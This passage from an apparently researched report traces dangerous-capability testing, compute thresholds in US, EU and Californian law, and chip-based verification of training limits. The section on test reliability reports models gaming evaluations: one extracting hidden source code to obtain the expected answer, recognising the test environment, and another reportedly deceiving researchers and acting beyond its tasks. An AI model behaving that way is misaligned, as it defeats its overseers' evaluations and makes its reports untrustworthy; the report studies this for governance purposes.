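Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues set out how developers and governments could use such tests. The 21 co-authors came from both technical safety and governance, and included Christiano, Yoshua Bengio, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Dafoe, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and distinguished tests of what a model can do from "alignment evaluations" of whether it tends to use its abilities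 harmfully. They proposed that developers delay or pause training after worrying results and that outside auditors check the most capable models, and suggested that regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release. They also thanked participants in two events in February 2023, including a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, so the two groups were already working together on the subject before OpenAI released GPT-4.

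In October 2023, seven months after ARC tested GPT-4, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for harmful behaviour. The EU Council approved the AI Act, which has its own requirement for evaluations, in May 2024. Britain and the United States also set up testing teams in this period.

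The people who had built the tests were available to advise on the rules. ARC Evals, which became METR when it left ARC in December 2023, responded to a US consultation on AI accountability in June 2023, according to METR's updates page. The page also lists three responses to other US proposals in 2024, including one on how to elicit a model's capabilities.

The lead over governments was small, however. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2024, although the study of replication and adaptation appeared in that period. While legislators were settling their requirements, METR, the best-known outside tester, had completed only one pre-release testing exercise.

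### Whether the work could have come sooner

Before about 2020, testers would have found few dangerous capabilities in AI models. A language model that could not write a working program or keep to a plan would have scored zero on any test of autonomous replication, well designed or not, so its failure would not have shown whether the test was any good. Testers in 2020 also could not have known how to get the best performance from the models they had. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

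Tasks also quickly become too easy for new models. METR (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated", meaning models were close to the top of the scale. Tasks from 2018 would have been useless by the time GPT-4 was released.

Work on everything except the tasks themselves could arguably have started earlier. The statistical methods described above are old and don't require a language model. Lawyers could have drafted agreements giving outside testers access to models before release, with enough time to test them and permission to fine-tune them. Researchers could have proposed which test results should stop a release and who should decide. An occasion for this work came in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier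 language model, because it feared misuse. OpenAI then released it in stages, without an agreed test for when this would be safe.

Governance researchers had started on some of these arrangements. Shevlane and colleagues drew on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) for the idea of reporting incidents, and on a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, two of those colleagues, for the idea that governments should track AI capabilities. But these proposals still needed a working test, and the technical researchers who could build one mostly took up that work from 2022 onward. This gap is the best evidence that the separation caused some delay.

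It is harder to say how much delay the separation caused. The clearest loss is in thresholds, the test results that a developer commits in advance to respond to. ARC Evals described the components of responsible scaling policies, which contain these commitments, in September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release. If someone had worked out those components by 2021, OpenAI might have had to declare beforehand what result from ARC would have changed its plans. The argument that testers would also have had better access to models is less convincing, because developers decide how much access to give. By 2026, technical safety and governance researchers had worked together for three years, and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still tested some models for only ten business days.

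### How reliable the tests are in 2026

The most basic difficulty is that testers are running out of tasks that models fail. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and could not find one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on evidence from Anthropic. Academic benchmarks have a similar problem. According to Understanding AI, the best model scored 13.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, when the exam came out in early 2025, and Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7 per cent.

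Harder tasks need more expert work because testers usually time people on them for comparison. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work. METR has nevertheless added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Models cannot yet take over writing the tests. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

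Cheating makes the scores that testers do obtain hard to interpret. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an even chance of success. In November 2025 the measure supported a fairly clear conclusion. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones with respect to automated AI research and replication.

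Seven months later, the same method broke down on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's June 2026 report gives three estimates, depending on how one treats such attempts:

- 11.3 hours if they count as failures, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if they are left out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
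- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR considered none of these a robust measurement, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so good test results are weak evidence that it will behave well in use. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers cannot determine whether a model has done so before its release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

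Testers have become better at elicitation since 2023. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the raw text of the model's reasoning and a second version that it called "railfree". When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, it used a variant with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. These methods reduce the risk of underestimating a model, but some risk remains because a later user may discover a prompt or tool that testers did not try.

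Partly for these reasons, outside testers now rely more on what developers tell them. METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and added a few tests of its own. METR (2026) also relied on a questionnaire and an interview when it judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better at tasks with checkable answers. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks and warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic's system card nevertheless describes external testing as consistent with the company's own judgement that the model's research abilities remained far below those of its staff. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card could think the outside check was stronger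 than it was.

Evaluators with deeper access may be unable to publish their evidence. METR saw much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A government that wanted to rely on the assessment would have to trust METR's judgement or obtain the evidence itself.

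### Whether results have changed a release

Test results usually affect the conditions under which a model is released rather than whether it is released. Anthropic used its tests to decide that Claude Opus 4.5 needed the safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 standard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes corresponding safeguards.

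An inconclusive result did not stop a launch either. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol available to selected partners on 26 June 2026, as R&D World reported, the same day METR published its three incompatible estimates. METR thought the model fell short of OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement, so the launch did not go against METR's advice. But a drug company whose main trial produced three incompatible results would have to run another trial before selling the drug.

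The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In late September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because of safety concerns (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

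OpenAI gave up a model that it expected to be a major improvement, so test results can outweigh a commercial interest. However, the decisive tests examined how the model tended to behave, not whether it had a dangerous capability. OpenAI ran the tests itself and judged the results by its own standard, which it could have lowered. The model's faults were also visible. METR's reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol implies that a model with the same tendencies but more skill at hiding them might have passed.

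### Answers to the four questions

Technical safety researchers at ARC were the first to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. They began in 2022 and tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. No government had required this work. This counts against the claim that separating technical safety from governance research left policymakers short of technical expertise, because technical researchers developed the tests on their own initiative and governance researchers joined them almost at once.

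The American government needed a way to test AI models for dangerous capabilities from October 2023, and the European Union needed one from 2024, when it adopted its own requirement. Testers had a basic method by then, but they had no adequate test for many of the risks in question.

Researchers could have worked out thresholds and terms of access two or three years earlier than they did, and closer contact between technical safety and governance researchers would probably have helped. But useful test tasks could not have come much earlier, because the models were too weak and the tasks would have gone out of date.

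The delay in testing models for dangerous capabilities did not clearly change any official decision. The most likely exception is lawmakers' choice to single out powerful models by their training compute rather than their capabilities, which they might have made differently if they had trusted the tests. But in 2026, after four years of work and with far more money than ARC Evals had at the start, METR could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. An extra two or three years of work before 2023 would probably not have produced tests reliable enough to decide which developers a law should cover.

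## Counting training compute for legal thresholds

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe used training compute rather than test results to decide which developers should face extra duties. One reason is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, while testing has to wait until there is a model to test. A regulator who wants a model protected from theft during training needs a measure that is available by then.

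Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text it has not seen. Models that predict better tend to do better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the use of compute in law on these grounds, but accepted that each of these relationships is imperfect and called compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They added that compute is a hard measure to cheat. A developer can make a model do badly on a particular benchmark, but a developer using the same methods cannot cut compute much without getting a worse model.

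Training runs that reach a high threshold are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small firms. A regulator would have few training runs to monitor, since only a few companies can train frontier models and they do so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

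### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, the estimate needs only the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D.

When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2N operations per token. The model then predicts the next token, and the training program works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes two multiplications and two additions per parameter, one pair to pass the error back to the previous layer and one pair to calculate the parameter's own correction. The backward pass therefore costs 4N operations, and the total is 6N per token. Over the whole of the training data, compute is

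C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly comparisons between tokens, which add a few per cent in a large model processing passages of ordinary length. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the formula the standard approximation. The formula also closely matches older published figures. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

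Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a little under two-thirds of the European threshold of 10²⁵ and about a sixteenth of the American one of 10²⁶. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure. This amount is nearly four times the European threshold but well short of the American one.

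| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |
| Small Llama model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 1.3% |
| First worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
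| Largest Llama 3 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

The formula can give the wrong answer for a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for any one token. Putting 400 billion into the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁵, far over the European threshold, but the true figure is about an eighth of the threshold.

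A second method starts from the hardware. The chips used for the largest Llama 3 model can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but they spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of that rate, 16,000 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 5.9 million seconds, or roughly 70 days, to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips. The two figures agree if the chips achieved 34 per cent rather than 40. This error is small compared with the tenfold gap between the thresholds.

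### Who did the counting

OpenAI published the best-known early count, "AI and Compute", in May 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used both of the methods above to estimate the compute behind prominent AI results. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, and presented this as a reason to prepare early for much more capable systems. Amodei had been the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* two years earlier, so a technical safety researcher helped produce this policy-relevant measurement more than five years before any of the laws.

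Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) made the count more reliable in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, and that from late 2015 companies began training models with 10 to 100 times more compute than other models of the time. Most of the researchers worked at universities, but Lennart Heim was at GovAI. In the same year, Sevilla and several of his coauthors founded Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes datasets of AI models with estimates of their training compute.

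Heim then turned to policy. In 2023 he and Janet Egan proposed that large cloud companies be required to identify the customers who buy the most computing power. A year later he and Koessler, also of GovAI, wrote their defence of thresholds, in which they recommended that regulators measure compute with a method from Sevilla's group. Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of thresholds, also used Epoch's data. The two sides barely disagreed about how much compute well-known models had used, which suggests the measurements were reliable.

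### The rules

The three main rules use the same unit but differ in what they count and in what happens to a developer above the line.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing power used to train the model, with no further detail | Notify the government and report on security and red-team tests | Revoked January 2025 |
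| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Work that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency reports, with further duties for large companies | In force |

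President Biden's order set initial compute thresholds and told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ operations, so the order was meant for the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler counted one existing model, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as above the European threshold of 10²⁵, and several others, including GPT-4, that were probably above it. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, and the provider can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

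The Act left open much of how to count training compute, and the Commission filled in many of the details with guidelines in July 2025, more than a year after the Council approved the law. Providers may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design, and they must include compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the thousands of developers who make small changes to open models normally don't take on a provider's obligations.

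SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, the Californian bill whose failure prompted *Techies Wanted*. Its compute count includes the compute used for later modifications to a model, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Developers above 10²⁶ operations have to publish a fairly general transparency report. Only those that also have annual revenue of more than $500 million have to publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition. Instead, the California Department of Technology reviews it and sends recommendations to the legislature, so the number can change only through a new law.

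### The case against thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, which gave Hooker a commercial reason to dislike such rules, but the essay's arguments don't depend on that. One complaint is that no government had explained its number. Neither the order nor the Act gave a reason for choosing 10²⁶ or 10²⁵.

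This is correct, and Heim and Koessler do not really dispute it. They write that a regulator could set the threshold above the frontier, to catch models with unpredictable new abilities; at the frontier, to check models that may already show warning signs; or below it, as a margin of safety. The American order set its threshold above the frontier and the European Act at it. Heim and Koessler's account of what the two thresholds achieve is sensible, but they offered it after both governments had chosen.

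Hooker also argued that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6 to 77.2 per cent in two years, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beat Falcon 180B, which is more than 20 times its size. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes more than twice the compute of GPT-3, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Some of the improvement in small models therefore came from training them for much longer, which raises their FLOP total and so is covered by a compute threshold.

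The rest of the improvement is real and comes from better data and methods, which let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the most advanced language models had still consistently been those with the most compute. Both points can be true, because new small models are mostly catching up with old large ones. Whether a compute threshold is suitable therefore depends on the purpose of the law. A threshold near the frontier will find the right models if lawmakers mainly want to see new capabilities when they first appear. But if they want to control every model that can, say, help someone make a weapon, a fixed threshold will fail within a few years, because smaller models below it will have the same ability.

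Distillation helps smaller models catch up faster. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its output to train a smaller "student", which can be nearly as capable while staying below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this loophole but notes that it may not work in Europe, where the Commission can also classify models by their capabilities. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't close the loophole unless the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher. Generating text takes only forward passes, so a teacher with 405 billion parameters can produce a trillion tokens for about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

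A related problem is that developers keep improving a model after the main training run. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites an estimate that these improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model above would count as 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP but could perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ or more. Heim and Koessler still wanted regulators to count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeat it many times. They suggested setting the threshold lower to allow for later improvements. This was reasonable advice in mid-2024, but it dated quickly because developers began using far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training program rewards good answers. California and the EU were probably right to count compute used after the main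 run.

Neither approach covers the compute a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it reasoned for longer. Repeated attempts also improve results, as they did when GPT-4o made 100 tries at each coding problem. Dean Ball, a policy writer, had thought the American threshold a "plausible first draft" for getting a few large companies to talk to the government. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argued that o1 and training runs spread over many sites weakened the case for anything stricter. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that none imposes any duty based on the compute used in answering.

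Adding this compute to the total would be a mistake, though. Answering takes about 2N operations per token and training takes about 6N, so a model has used as much compute for answering as for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A popular model can reach that point by answering millions of easy questions. The total would then measure popularity, which may be worth regulating, but it would be a poor measure of what the model can do for one determined user. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds remain useful for identifying models at the training stage, and that governments need other rules for what happens afterwards.

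### A first filter

Heim and Koessler's main reply to Hooker is that she judged thresholds by a purpose they should not serve. In their view, a threshold should determine which developers have to notify the government and test their models, and the test results should then determine which safeguards are necessary. Similarly, European law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Heim and Koessler found that the order and the AI Act already used compute mostly in this way, and said that Hooker's essay lacked "an accurate representation" of both.

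Using the threshold as a first filter answers much of the critique. Hooker pointed out, for example, that two models with the same compute get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training. A first filter should treat them the same, because the evaluation that follows will show the difference. But the threshold then depends on those evaluations, which in 2026 are still less reliable than Heim and Koessler's scheme requires. A first filter also misses dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody will be required to test them.

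The threshold for biological models is the clearest case of one that the evidence did not support. The American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins. By mid-2024 one such model had used about six times that much compute, and Hooker noted that it did not appear to be more dangerous than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Even Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such thresholds made sense at all, because the scaling laws for specialised biological models were not well established.

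Hooker proposed two replacements: a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures. The first would limit the number of regulated models, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors did. An index would track danger better, but it would bring back the unreliable tests that lawmakers avoided by using compute.

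It is unclear whether a fixed compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better methods let people build the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless, so there are also reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler discuss both possibilities and do not settle on a rule.

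### Thresholds in late 2026

Leading models are trained with far more compute than when lawmakers chose their thresholds. Compute that doubles every six months grows tenfold in about 20 months. The leading models now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so a threshold that was at the frontier in 2024 is now about a hundredth of the current level.

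In October 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive is Dario Amodei, who counted training compute in 2018. Sacks has a point, because computation is getting cheaper. If 10²⁵ operations cost $7 million in 2024, and the price has continued to halve about every two years, they now cost roughly $3 million, which many start-ups can afford. But this supports raising the threshold, or adding a revenue test like California's, more than it supports having no threshold.

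Regulators could also have many more models to oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of those would exceed 10²⁶. Governments that already struggle to hire technical staff would find it hard to scrutinise that many.

There is no consensus on the right threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four include a numerical threshold at which training would be forbidden, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the strictest of these would ban the 70-billion-parameter model in the first worked example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators still had no independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

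Lawmakers still use compute thresholds. New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and *Beyond Training* still gave the European threshold as 10²⁵ in September. Some policymakers are now adding other measures. A 2026 US order uses a classified benchmark of capabilities, and in California, the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI developers. Whom to regulate is one of the decisions that even California still has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues.

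### What came late

Researchers had worked out how to count training compute before any government needed to. Amodei and Hernandez published a usable method in 2018, and Sevilla and colleagues had a better dataset by 2022. The US government was the first to need either, in October 2023. Technical safety researchers and governance researchers both contributed, so the separation did little to hold this work back.

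When Heim and Koessler surveyed the literature on compute thresholds in 2024, after both the order and the AI Act, they called it "relatively scarce" and found only a few papers that discussed using compute as a threshold, the earliest from 2023. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) still described the design of AI thresholds as "nascent". Lawmakers had a good way to measure compute but very little advice on where to set the threshold, what to count toward it, what should happen to a developer above it, or when to change it.

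Some of this advice could not have come much sooner, because finding the level of compute at which models become dangerous depends on evaluations that were not yet possible in 2020. The rest required only public data, arithmetic and some legal drafting. Anyone who had read "AI and Compute" could have worked out that a fixed number would be overtaken within a few years and written rules for updating it. The questions about fine-tuning and synthetic data that the Commission answered in 2025 were harder to foresee, though lawyers working with people who trained models could have raised many of them before the Act passed. Closer contact between the two communities would plausibly have shortened the delay. The small size of the field is a competing explanation, since Heim was already at a governance centre in 2022 and was one of very few people doing this work.

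Earlier research probably would not have changed the main decisions. Both governments used compute largely as Heim and Koessler later recommended, and President Trump revoked the American order for reasons other than the design of its threshold. But earlier research might well have improved the details. The White House might have dropped the separate threshold for biology, and the EU might have tied its threshold to the frontier from the start, as its own definition of "high-impact capabilities" already implied. These flaws have done modest harm so far, but the harm will grow as more small developers cross a threshold that lawmakers set for the largest ones.

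## Verifying limits on AI development

The European and Californian laws rely on developers to report their own training compute. A regulator who suspects a false report can demand records and impose a fine. A government that has agreed with a rival state to limit AI development has no such power over the rival, and it will be reluctant to hold back its own developers if it cannot tell whether the rival is doing the same.

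The evidence needed to verify limits on AI development is often secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a useful model and training a forbidden one require the same hardware and may differ only in the code and data used. Companies hide these from competitors, and states hide them from each other. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A developer must also show that none of its other chips were used to train a forbidden model, so showing inspectors one permitted training run is not enough.

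### Shavit's proposal

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs without exposing their secrets. His method has four steps, and later proposals reuse several of them.

Governments would first track the chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so officials could count the chips as they left the factory and follow each one to its buyer. A directory would link every chip's serial number to an owner. The scheme covers only specialised data-centre chips, not personal computers or gaming hardware.

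The chips then record traces of what they do. At random moments the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short string calculated from the copy. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, but anyone who has the weights can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. The owner can therefore keep the weights secret but cannot later present different weights as the ones the chip held.

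In the third step, inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

Finally, the developer has to account for each hash. During training it keeps a transcript of the training data in order, the settings, and saved versions of the model from different points in the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspectors choose a few stretches between consecutive saved versions, repeat those, and compare the results. They do this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world. The inspectors learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run obeyed the rule, but they never see the data or the weights. The rule could be a limit on training compute,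 a ban on certain training data, or a maximum score on a test of some dangerous capability.

### How many chips inspectors need to see

Suppose that 1 per cent of an owner's chips were used in a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was. The same formula gives the chance of repeated failures in a capability test. A sample of 300 works about as well for an owner with 3 million chips as for one with 30,000, provided that 1 per cent of the chips were used in the run in both cases.

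| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A run of a given size and length needs a fixed number of chips, so the share of an owner's chips it uses falls as the owner acquires more. An owner with ten times as many chips therefore needs about ten times as many inspections.

Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that were used in a violation but recorded nothing by chance. If each chip records a trace every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days, about 5 per cent of the chips used in the violation will have no trace (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). In the example above, this raises the required sample from 299 chips to 314.

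Shavit used the formula to estimate the size of a global inspectorate. The inspectorate would need a 90 per cent chance of detecting any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the current European threshold, within 30 days of its completion. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, such a run would occupy about 1,300 of them (0.013 per cent) for a month. Inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one person can check 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, around the level of today's leading models, would require about a hundredth as many inspections for the same stock of chips.

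The sampling is therefore the easy part. It works only if inspectors can tell when a chip they examine has been used to break the rules, which requires technology that Shavit did not claim to have. Shavit described the proposal as a high-level design rather than a "shovel-ready" solution. Nobody had a method for checking transcripts that was both efficient and provably hard to fool. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors also had no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so governments would have to exempt some chips at first.

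### What engineers have built

The most widely available verification technology is confidential computing, a security feature that chip companies developed for commercial reasons. It lets a chip run a program on private data so that the other party sees the result but not the data. Nvidia's two recent generations of AI chips, Hopper and Blackwell, support it. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack of Oxford describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The three inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without any having to reveal its data. Harack thinks others could use this approach at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not have attackers like the United States or China in mind.

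Checks on a chip's location are at an earlier stage. In the simplest version, servers in known places send a signal to the chip and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers together can show roughly which region the chip is in, but not which building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at MIRI, estimates that location checks would take two to four years to design and introduce. It notes that inspectors could count chips and put up security cameras immediately, if the country concerned let them in.

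Network monitoring has advanced fastest since then. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres, which is their main advantage over new chip features. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a system that taps every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world and stores hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick one of these hashes and ask for the original data. They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

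The auditor then has to check that the data came from the work the owner declared, by running that work again. Shavit warned in 2023 that hardware noise would make two runs of the same training diverge. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), another MIRI paper, removes much of this difficulty for inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. It traces the differences to the way chips round numbers and shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly, so an auditor can ask for a perfect match rather than an approximate one.

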